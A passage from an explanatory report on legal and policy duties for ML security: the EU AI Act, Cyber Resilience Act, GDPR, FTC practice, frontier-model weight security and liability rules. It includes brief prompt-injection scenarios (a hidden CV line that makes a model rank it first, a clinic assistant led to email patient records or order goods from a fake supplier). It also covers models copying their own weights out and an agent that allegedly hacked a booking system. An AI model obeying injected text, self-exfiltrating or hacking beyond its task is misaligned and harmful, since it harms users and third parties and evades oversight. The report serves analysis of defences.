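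The requirement applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the risk assessment. If a requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the manufacturer can justify leaving it out and reduce the risk in other ways, for example by limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users. A manufacturer would have a much better case if its assistant needed a person's approval to send mail. But authorities might reject the argument and treat the vulnerability as a reason not to sell the product.

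A product must also minimise its own negative impact on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. This would apply to an agent that floods someone's server with requests, but an agent that only copies files from the server may not affect availability.

The CRA does not cover medical devices, cars or certified aviation products, which have their own rules. Its main duties do not apply to open-source software if the developer makes no money from it. It covers cloud services only if a product needs them to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for their design. Otherwise, medium-sized and large cloud companies fall under NIS 2, a separate EU directive on network security.

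The product requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products sold before then have to meet them only if they are substantially modified. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026, and it covers older products too.

### How the CRA counts towards Article 15

When a product is both a connected product under the CRA and a high-risk system under the AI Act, Article 12 of the CRA lets its manufacturer use the same security work for both laws. Authorities treat the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act as met if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the CRA's requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Digital Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find.

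The CRA's preamble requires the risk assessment for such a product to consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, so strong passwords and encryption will not be enough to qualify. The manufacturer must separately meet Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness.

Makers of AI medical devices can't use this rule, because the CRA excludes medical devices. Article 15 starts to apply to the listed uses on 2 December 2027, nine days before Article 12 of the CRA does.

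### Securing personal data

Article 32 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018. It binds controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle the data for them. In the clinic example, the clinic is the controller and the AI company that runs the model is normally a processor. Both must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", considering the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risk to people. Article 32's examples include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of the measures.

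The GDPR doesn't mention attacks on ML, but it covers their consequences when personal data is involved. A company that has secured its database may still be in breach if its chatbot reveals customers' phone numbers memorized during training. Giving an appointment-booking assistant access to every patient's diagnosis would be hard to defend as appropriate, since narrower access would be enough and cost almost nothing.

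The AI Act leaves these duties in place, so complying with Article 15 does not excuse a company that failed to protect personal data. But the GDPR does not apply if a system handles no personal data. For example, an attacker who poisons a model for predicting crop yields may ruin a farmer without exposing anyone's records.

### "Reasonable security" in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The ban doesn't mention computers, but the FTC argues that weak security can be unfair, because customers can't inspect a company's servers and the company could often have prevented the harm cheaply. A company acts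 deceptively if it promises good security and doesn't provide it.

The meaning of "reasonable" security has emerged case by case. DFRLab's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024) examined the FTC's complaints and settlements over unfair or deceptive security practices and identified 12 expected practices, including encrypting data, installing patches, testing systems, overseeing suppliers and having a way to receive vulnerability reports. To judge whether a company fell short, the FTC considers whether the attack was foreseeable, whether a fix was available and what the fix cost. It also considers its own earlier cases. Expert warnings, industry practice and previous attacks can show that a company should have foreseen the attack.

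Illuminate, an education technology company, suffered a breach that affected 10 million students. The FTC alleged that the company could have avoided its failures with readily available and fairly cheap measures, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education*. The FTC brought one count of unfair security and two of deception, one of them over the company's promises to notify people promptly. It approved the final order on 5 June 2026, according to National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026).

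The case against Illusory, which ran a platform for moving digital assets between blockchains, is closer to the problems ML developers face. In 2022, attackers exploited a flaw in its code and caused losses of more than $100 million. According to the law firm's summary of the complaint in Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education*, the FTC charged that Illusory failed to follow reasonable software development practices. The FTC can therefore object to how a company builds a product as well as to how it stores data. By the same reasoning, it could challenge a developer that released a model without testing it for obvious attacks.

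Applying the test to ML is still difficult. Suppose a company sells schools a tutoring assistant that reads students' messages, and a hidden instruction makes it send the students' private details to an attacker. The attack was foreseeable because NIST and other agencies had published warnings about prompt injection, and those warnings could be evidence that the company should have known of the risk. Limiting what the assistant could read and send would have cost the company little, so the FTC would have a strong argument if the company hadn't done so.

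Its case would be weaker if the company had limited the permissions sensibly and the attack had succeeded anyway. No complete fix for the model was available. The established practices don't settle how much adversarial testing is enough, how carefully a developer must check its training data, or whether a company may reasonably sell an assistant with a serious known weakness if it warns the buyer.

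Penalties are also uncertain. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court blocked the FTC's usual way of seeking refunds or recovering profits in court, as Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) explains. A first case often ends in an order to improve security, and the company faces civil penalties only if it later breaks that order. The FTC has also made companies delete models built with improperly obtained data. This could cost an ML developer more than a fine, but Privacy Security Academy considers it unclear whether the agency's current leadership will continue the practice.

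### The duties compared

The table gives the maximum EU fines. Where it shows both a sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, the higher figure normally applies to companies, but under the AI Act the lower one applies to small and mid-sized firms. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes the fine that the Digital Omnibus added for companies that fail to cooperate under Article 25.

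| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a high-risk system resistant to attack (AI Act, Article 15) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | €15 million or 3% |
| Follow instructions, oversee, monitor and keep logs (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployer | Same dates | €15 million or 3% |
| Help a new provider; agree terms with suppliers (AI Act, Article 25) | First provider; new provider and its suppliers | Same dates | €15 million or 3% |
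| Build and maintain a secure product (CRA) | Manufacturer | 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% |
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (CRA) | Manufacturer | 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% |
| Secure personal data (GDPR, Article 32) | Controller and processor | 25 May 2018 | €10 million or 2% |
| Avoid unfair or deceptive security practices (FTC Act, section 5) | Most businesses | Already in force | Usually an order; civil penalties for breaking it |

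### A chatbot that starts ranking job applicants

Suppose an employer buys a general-purpose chatbot to answer staff questions about holidays and expenses. In 2028 its personnel department starts using the chatbot to rank job applicants. One applicant adds a line of white text to their CV telling the model to rank that CV first, and the model does.

Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the employer became the provider of a high-risk system when it changed the chatbot's purpose. It must now meet all the requirements of Article 15, including protection against poisoning, for a model that it did not train and can't inspect. The personnel department may have made this change by typing a new prompt, without asking a lawyer or an engineer.

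The vendor would ordinarily have to help, but it owes no cooperation under that rule if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor can easily add such a sentence to its terms, and many probably will. This exception is fair to a vendor that never meant its chatbot to judge people, but it leaves the employer with the full legal duty and little of the information needed to fulfil it.

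The employer might still rely on the separate rule about written agreements with suppliers, because the vendor's exemption does not mention it. The vendor would reply that it never agreed to supply a recruitment system. The Act does not resolve this conflict, although the Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25. Until those guidelines are issued, an employer would be safer buying a product made for recruitment, or getting the vendor's written agreement before changing the chatbot's use.

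If the employer had started using the system to rank applicants before 2 December 2027, it could probably have avoided these duties until the system's design changed significantly. The GDPR would still have applied as soon as the system processed an applicant's CV.

### The clinic's assistant under the law

The clinic's inbox assistant, which emailed 300 patient records to an attacker, is probably outside the high-risk list because it drafts replies to messages and makes no medical decisions. If so, neither Article 15 nor Article 26 would apply to it, even after 2027. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, even when they handle records as sensitive as those in a high-risk system.

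The CRA would not help much either. The clinic built the assistant for its own use and never sold it, so it is not a manufacturer. The AI company provides its model as a cloud service, which falls under NIS 2 rather than the CRA unless the service is part of the company's own product. A software firm that sold the clinic a finished assistant would be a manufacturer and would have to handle the assistant's vulnerabilities throughout the support period.

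The GDPR applies because the assistant handled patients' data. The clinic would have to explain why it gave the assistant access to every diagnosis and let it send mail unsupervised. The AI company would have to show that its own security measures were appropriate to its part of the work.

If the attacker had instead made the assistant order €20,000 worth of surgical gloves from a fake supplier, the attack might not have leaked any personal data. In that case, none of the three EU laws would clearly have required the clinic to prevent it, and the clinic would have to try to recover the loss through its contracts or insurance.

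### Do the laws duplicate each other?

A company that sells recruitment software in the EU can be subject to all three laws. It then has to assess risks to job applicants, to the product and to personal data, and it could answer to different authorities for the same weakness. A small firm could have to pay lawyers to describe the same access controls separately for each law.

EU legislators acted on this complaint. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) argues that Article 12 of the CRA prevents duplicate checks, both within a company and by regulators. Manufacturers may also include the CRA risk assessment in the one they prepare under another law. The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to identify regulated products whose own safety rules protect people at least as well as parts of the AI Act, and to limit the duplicated duties for those products.

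The remaining overlap is mostly in paperwork, because each law covers something that the others miss. The GDPR protects personal data, but doesn't apply to a poisoned model that contains none. The CRA makes manufacturers support their products for years, but excludes medical devices and many cloud services. The AI Act covers manipulated decisions and places duties on deployers, but only for high-risk systems. Removing any one law would leave some systems with no specific security duty, as the clinic's fake order shows.

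Companies have a stronger case when they complain that the law is vague. All three laws require "appropriate" security, and none specifies what that means for a weakness that nobody can fully fix. Complying with EN 304 223 doesn't establish that a company's security is appropriate. Companies that followed a standard formally recognised by the EU under the AI Act would be presumed to comply, but delays to such standards are one reason legislators postponed the high-risk duties.

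## Extra duties for developers of the most capable models

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators have given them security duties beyond those of ordinary ML companies for two reasons. First, their model weights are worth stealing, because training a model takes an enormous amount of computing power while copying its weights takes almost none. A thief can also retrain the copy to remove the safe behaviour its developer taught it. Second, these models can attack other people's computers, as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face showed.

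Some controls guard against both intruders and the model itself, because a model that can break into computers might also copy its own weights to a machine outside the company. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, lists this possibility alongside theft by a hostile state. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* counts weight security among the measures for blocking a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend.

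### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote in 2024 for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to attack model weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state agencies. They then defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the strongest attacker that a company should be able to stop.

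| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

SL4 and SL5 involve similar attackers and differ mainly in how much the attacker wants the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to write detailed requirements for the top level, assumes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. The RAND report called protection against such attackers "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's reasons for changing its own policy.

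Much of the work at the lower levels is ordinary access control. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, and expected them to confine weights to data centres. Anthropic (2026) lists controls that the company planned in October 2024. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would have tools for working without direct access to the weights. The company also planned to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm when opened.

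A company could protect its weights well and still lose the knowledge needed to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to training methods and design know-how, and identifies 44 ways to attack them. Controls on files are not enough, because an employee can give some of these secrets away in a short conversation.

The leading companies don't publish their levels on RAND's scale, so the speaker in *Security* could offer only a personal estimate. In 2026 Anthropic still measured itself against its own ASL-3 standard, which differs from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. SL3 covers insider threats, whereas in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. OpenAI also uses its own scale. Customers and governments can't compare the companies' security from what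 is published, though that doesn't prove the security is weak.

### Article 55 and the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. *Article 55* requires providers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. *Recital 115* adds that protection should, if appropriate, cover the model's whole life cycle, including the months before release when only the developer has the weights.

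"Adequate" is as vague as the "appropriate" security in Article 15, but for Article 55 the EU has published a more specific code of practice. Providers may rely on it to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security commitments. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show that it does in some other way.

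A company that signs the code must define a security goal by naming the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. The company must then adopt the code's security measures or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. It must keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, and restrict which people and software can reach them. It must also vet staff who have access and run models in isolated environments so that the models can't copy themselves out. Independent outsiders should test whether these measures work. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the requirements as covering physical security and insider risk as well as computer networks.

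These protections must last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The code exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

The code's minimum list of attackers resembles the one for RAND's SL3, but the code doesn't require a company to reach SL3. *Safety and Security Framework*, a template by the evaluation group METR, specifies at least that level. Under the code, two companies with equally dangerous models could choose different security goals, and the Commission would have to decide whether the weaker goal was adequate.

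### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law sets no minimum for these practices, so a developer that publishes a modest framework and follows it has complied. A developer that breaks its framework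 can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had stronger requirements. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* praised the bill for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal briefing, dates the final version to 27 March 2026.

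The amendments aligned the Act with SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large frontier developers will have to implement, publish and follow their frameworks from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

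New York could still go further than California, because the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. If the department required specific controls for model weights, New York developers would have to adopt them even if their own plans did not include them. Illinois's law of mid-2026 is similar to the other two, but it also requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of their compliance, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

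### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

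Members of Congress made several proposals in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft in June. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, two of the representatives behind the draft and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. A developer's duties would depend on its size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the Act's sponsors as wanting to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

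A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, but it would also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company under a duty of care could be at fault for weak security even if it had followed its published plan, so developers might find this law harder to satisfy than the state laws it replaced. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

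### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends industry-wide security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself plans only to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including for these models.

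Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 security for models that can automate AI research. Its own plans for that stage include researching how to stop the best-resourced attackers and logging all critical development work. AI systems would search these logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other models.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* found that the revised policy dropped this commitment and turned SL4 into a recommendation, but did not lower any existing protection. In return, Anthropic promised to publish risk reports every three to six months.

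Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This makes some sense for theft, since one developer's strong security achieves little if a spy can steal an equally good model from a competitor. It makes much less sense for a company whose model is clearly the best, and Anthropic still commits to delaying development when it has a significant lead with a model capable of automating AI research. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues more harshly that if the recommendations are what it would take to keep the world safe, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

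On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by at least six weeks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes this as a delay to training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company wanted stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking and might wait longer if its progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic evidently still pauses when it sees a reason to, but it no longer makes a general promise to do so that outsiders can cite.

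OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two sets of capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 analysis, pointed out that the framework didn't specify what the Critical safeguards would be.

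That gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI was responding to models reaching the Critical threshold for cyber capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. OpenAI also began monitoring its Astra model whenever it acts as an agent, including in training and evaluation. This tightens security, but it mainly helps contain the model and does less to prevent theft.

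Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the closest of the three to RAND's scale. Its September 2025 version recommended SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for biological and cyber risk, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research thresholds. But Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, presented the security levels as recommendations, arguing that they would achieve much less if other developers didn't adopt them.

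### Publishing a plan and reaching a level

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish a security plan, so a regulator compares a company's conduct with the company's own promises. Article 55 instead requires developers to be secure, which means comparing their conduct with an outside measure, such as whether a criminal gang could steal the weights. However, the required level of security is only "adequate", a term so loose that a company has considerable freedom to choose its own target.

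AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the first approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a serious argument, because a 2024 law that fixed the controls for model weights might not have covered models that try to copy themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation would rather have agencies set and enforce minimum standards that the agencies could update.

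R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that publishing detailed reports could expose vulnerabilities. California lets developers redact their frameworks to protect cybersecurity, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes, but the redacted details may be the ones an outsider would need to judge the framework. An independent auditor who could read the full framework would help, provided the auditor also judged whether it was good enough.

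Requiring companies to follow their own plans may also encourage them to promise less. Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep their main voluntary policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in compliance frameworks, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of its wider approach to "specific regulatory obligations". California therefore may not be able to use SB 53 to enforce an ambitious security promise made in a voluntary policy, though the companies may have separated the documents simply because the laws use their own definitions.

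#### A model that never leaves the company

The difference matters most for a model with no customers. In 2027, a large American developer might train its best model yet and decide not to sell it. For a year, its engineers might use the model to write code and run experiments. The model's weights would be more valuable to a thief than those of any model on sale, and the model would have access to the company's own systems.

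Article 55 may not apply, because the AI Act covers models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. If the company later releases the model in Europe, the code's life-cycle commitments should also cover the earlier period, since they specifically protect unreleased weights. If it never does, the strongest of these legal duties could fail to cover the most dangerous model. The company might struggle to argue that a year of everyday coding was "research", but the model would still not be on the market.

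SB 53 also covers unreleased models. A company's framework must describe how it secures their weights and manages the risks of using them internally, and the RAISE Act will require a similar framework. But SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a new model until the company releases it, so the public may learn how the company treats unreleased models in general without learning that a particular one exists.

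If a company commits in its framework to having two people approve any access to the weights, and a manager lets one engineer copy them alone, the company has broken the law. The same copying may be lawful if the company committed only to "access controls suited to the risk". As of December 2026, neither state law required the company to be able to stop a criminal gang.

The voluntary policies cover some of what the laws miss. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a Critical threshold. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. Its regular risk reports must also cover, at a minimum, internal models that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An internal model only slightly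 riskier than the last one might appear in neither the analysis nor the reports, and each company decides whether its own models have met the thresholds.

### Do these duties entrench the largest companies?

Strict security is expensive, and a company with its own data centres and hundreds of security staff can afford it more easily than a start-up. If the law required SL4, a small developer might have to rent computing power from one of its largest competitors or stop training frontier models. Large companies would therefore have a commercial reason to support strict rules.

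The present laws mostly avoid this problem through their thresholds. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* concludes that the Act covers the country's largest AI developers and that its $500 million revenue test brings it into line with California's law. A developer below that figure does not have to publish a framework, even if it trains a very large model. Costs are also modest for developers above it, because much of California's SB 53 writes into law what major companies already claim to do, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Brookings expects some start-ups to adopt the same practices to win customers and investors, so smaller firms may feel commercial pressure to follow the rules even where they are exempt.

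The exemption for smaller developers creates a security problem, because a start-up with a very capable model and weak security would be an attractive target for thieves regardless of its revenue. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The EU's threshold depends on computing power, so it can cover small companies, and it will cover more of them as computing gets cheaper.

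Open release is harder to reconcile with strict security. Publishing a model's weights makes it pointless to protect them from theft, and none of these laws forbids publication. The EU code ends the duty to protect weights once they are published and exempts models weaker than those already available for download, so its security rules barely restrict developers behind the frontier. But Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would require a strong argument that stolen weights wouldn't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. A developer that can't make that argument about theft can hardly make it about publication, which gives everyone access to the weights. A law based on those recommendations would therefore probably prevent the open release of the most dangerous models, whatever the developer's size.

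## Who should bear the cost of insecure machine learning

When a precaution fails, or nobody takes it, and someone suffers a loss, the law has to decide whether the victim or a company that built or used the system should bear it. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) treats the choice between these rules as a core dispute. Which company the rule applies to also matters.

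### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

The economic argument for making developers pay is that losses should fall on whoever can prevent them most cheaply, because a company usually spends money on prevention only if it would otherwise bear the loss. One change to a model can protect everyone who uses it, so the developer can usually prevent harm more cheaply than its customers can.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model to answer customers, and each has a 3% chance per year of losing $500,000 to an attack. A fix would cut the chance to 1%, saving each company an average of $10,000 a year. Building the fix would cost each company $15,000 a year, so none of them does it. The model's developer could build it once for all of them for $2 million a year and prevent $10 million in losses. But the developer doesn't bear those losses, so it would spend $2 million and save itself nothing.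 It doesn't build the fix either, and about 20 companies a year suffer losses that the fix would have prevented.

If the developer had to compensate the deployers, the fix would cut its expected bill from $15 million a year to $5 million, giving the developer a strong reason to build it. The market could in principle produce the same result. The developer could build the fix and charge each customer $2,000 more, which customers should be glad to pay if they could tell that the fix worked.

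The developer's precaution may not be the cheapest, as this argument claims, because deployers control permissions and data. Suppose each deployer could get the same protection for $1,000 by requiring a person to approve refunds. That would cost $1 million in all, half the price of the developer's fix. But if the developer had to compensate every loss, the deployers would have little reason to spend the $1,000.

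The argument still holds against this objection if it applies to each precaution separately, so that the developer pays for poor testing and the deployer pays for excessive permissions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, similarly proposes that governments require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI benefits from sharing the burden, but the published standards divide the work in much the same way. The hard cases are attacks that succeed only if both the developer and the deployer fail, like the one on the clinic.

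### Outsiders who never chose the system

A deployer can refuse to buy a model, or ask for a lower price or a promise of compensation. A stranger whose computer an AI agent breaks into has none of these options and may get nothing from the agent's work. If a company profits from an activity that endangers strangers, it seems unfair to make the strangers bear the losses, even when the company was careful.

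In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The law applies strict liability to such activities, which it calls "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Weil emphasizes harm to third parties more than how AI companies serve their own customers. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, also argues for strict liability, on the grounds that developers can't fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure.

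The harm can be ordinary. Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class.

Unlike the victim of a dynamite blast, the owner of a hacked computer may have been able to prevent the harm. A company that ignored a security update for a year could easily have protected itself, and guaranteed compensation would weaken its reason to do so. Courts can address this by reducing compensation for careless victims. Owners would also still want to avoid break-ins because money doesn't fully repair the disruption to a business.

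The argument does not settle who should pay the stranger. The developer trained the agent, the deployer may have given it internet access, and the user chose the task.

### Buyers who can't judge what they buy

Competition rewards secure products only if buyers can recognise them. Deployers often can't, because inspecting a model's weights or running a round of tests won't reveal every weakness. In the earlier example, the developer that built the fix and raised its price by $2,000 might lose customers to a rival that only claimed to be secure. Liability would give both developers a reason to improve security even when buyers can't see the improvement.

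The UK government has accepted part of this argument for software in general. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government's impact assessment for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mentioned an "information asymmetry between vendors and buyers". Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, wrote in 2025 that the industry knew how to build secure products but lacked sufficient commercial incentives. His point about incentives fully holds for ML, but his point about knowledge does not, because nobody yet knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. Stronger incentives may therefore improve security less in ML than in ordinary software.

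If the problem is that deployers don't know how secure a model is, better information might solve it without changing who bears the losses. Developers could publish test results, and independent auditors could certify models. This would help a large bank, which can employ people to read an audit, more than a small clinic. A certificate may also mean little once the developer updates the model. But deployers know what permissions they have granted a model, so not knowing how secure it is doesn't excuse granting excessive ones.

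### The problem of many hands

After the clinic's data leak, the AI company, the technician who built the assistant and perhaps a manager who approved it could each say that their part was small or reasonable. A patient who had to prove that one party's carelessness caused the leak might lose against all of them. This is called the problem of many hands, and it is a reason for the law to decide in advance who is liable to the victim.

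Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, showed how many people the technical work involves. They followed an input through a deployed ML system, identified where an attacker could interfere, and matched each kind of attack to the professionals best placed to stop it:

| Where or how the attack happens | Suggested defence | Who should handle it |
|---|---|---|
| The input itself | Process inputs before they reach the model | System and software developers |
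| Sensors and other devices | Testing | Operations engineers |
| Communication channel | Network defences and encryption | Network and IT security staff |
| Operating system | Intrusion detection and access control | Network and IT security staff |
| The model's structure | Formal methods | Data and ML scientists |
| Repeated probing of the model | Models that keep changing and learning | Data and ML scientists, with network staff |

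Gupta and Dasgupta concluded that these groups need to plan their defences together, which is good engineering. They also found that most defences other than input processing didn't suit systems already in use, which supports the case for making developers responsible for weaknesses in the model. But the paper left out data poisoning because it happens during training. It also assigned tasks to professions without settling which company should pay if one of them fails, and the problem of many hands arises when responsibility is shared like this without naming anyone.

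Making one company responsible in advance can be unfair to it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tended to place responsibility first on the company that trained the model, according to The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*. Meta objected that many actors help build generative AI systems.

The law can meet much of this objection by separating who pays the victim from who finally bears the cost. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any liable company, which can then recover the others' shares from them. Suppose a developer is 60% responsible for a $100,000 loss and a deployer 40%. The victim can collect all $100,000 from the developer, which then claims $40,000 from the deployer. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer loses the $40,000. That is hard on the developer, but otherwise the victim, who had no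 part in causing the loss, would bear it.

### What the EU's product liability law covers

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write it into national law by then. The German Bundestag scheduled a vote on its bill for 8 October, Hausding (2026) reported in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The new German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Products already on the market generally stay under the old rules.

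The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Liability is strict, which means victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they do have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a security vulnerability can make it defective.

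Several of the rules matter particularly for ML:

- A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a criminal exploited the vulnerability. A court can reduce it if the victim was at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install an update.
- A manufacturer that still controls a product can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. This could include a company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result.
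- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

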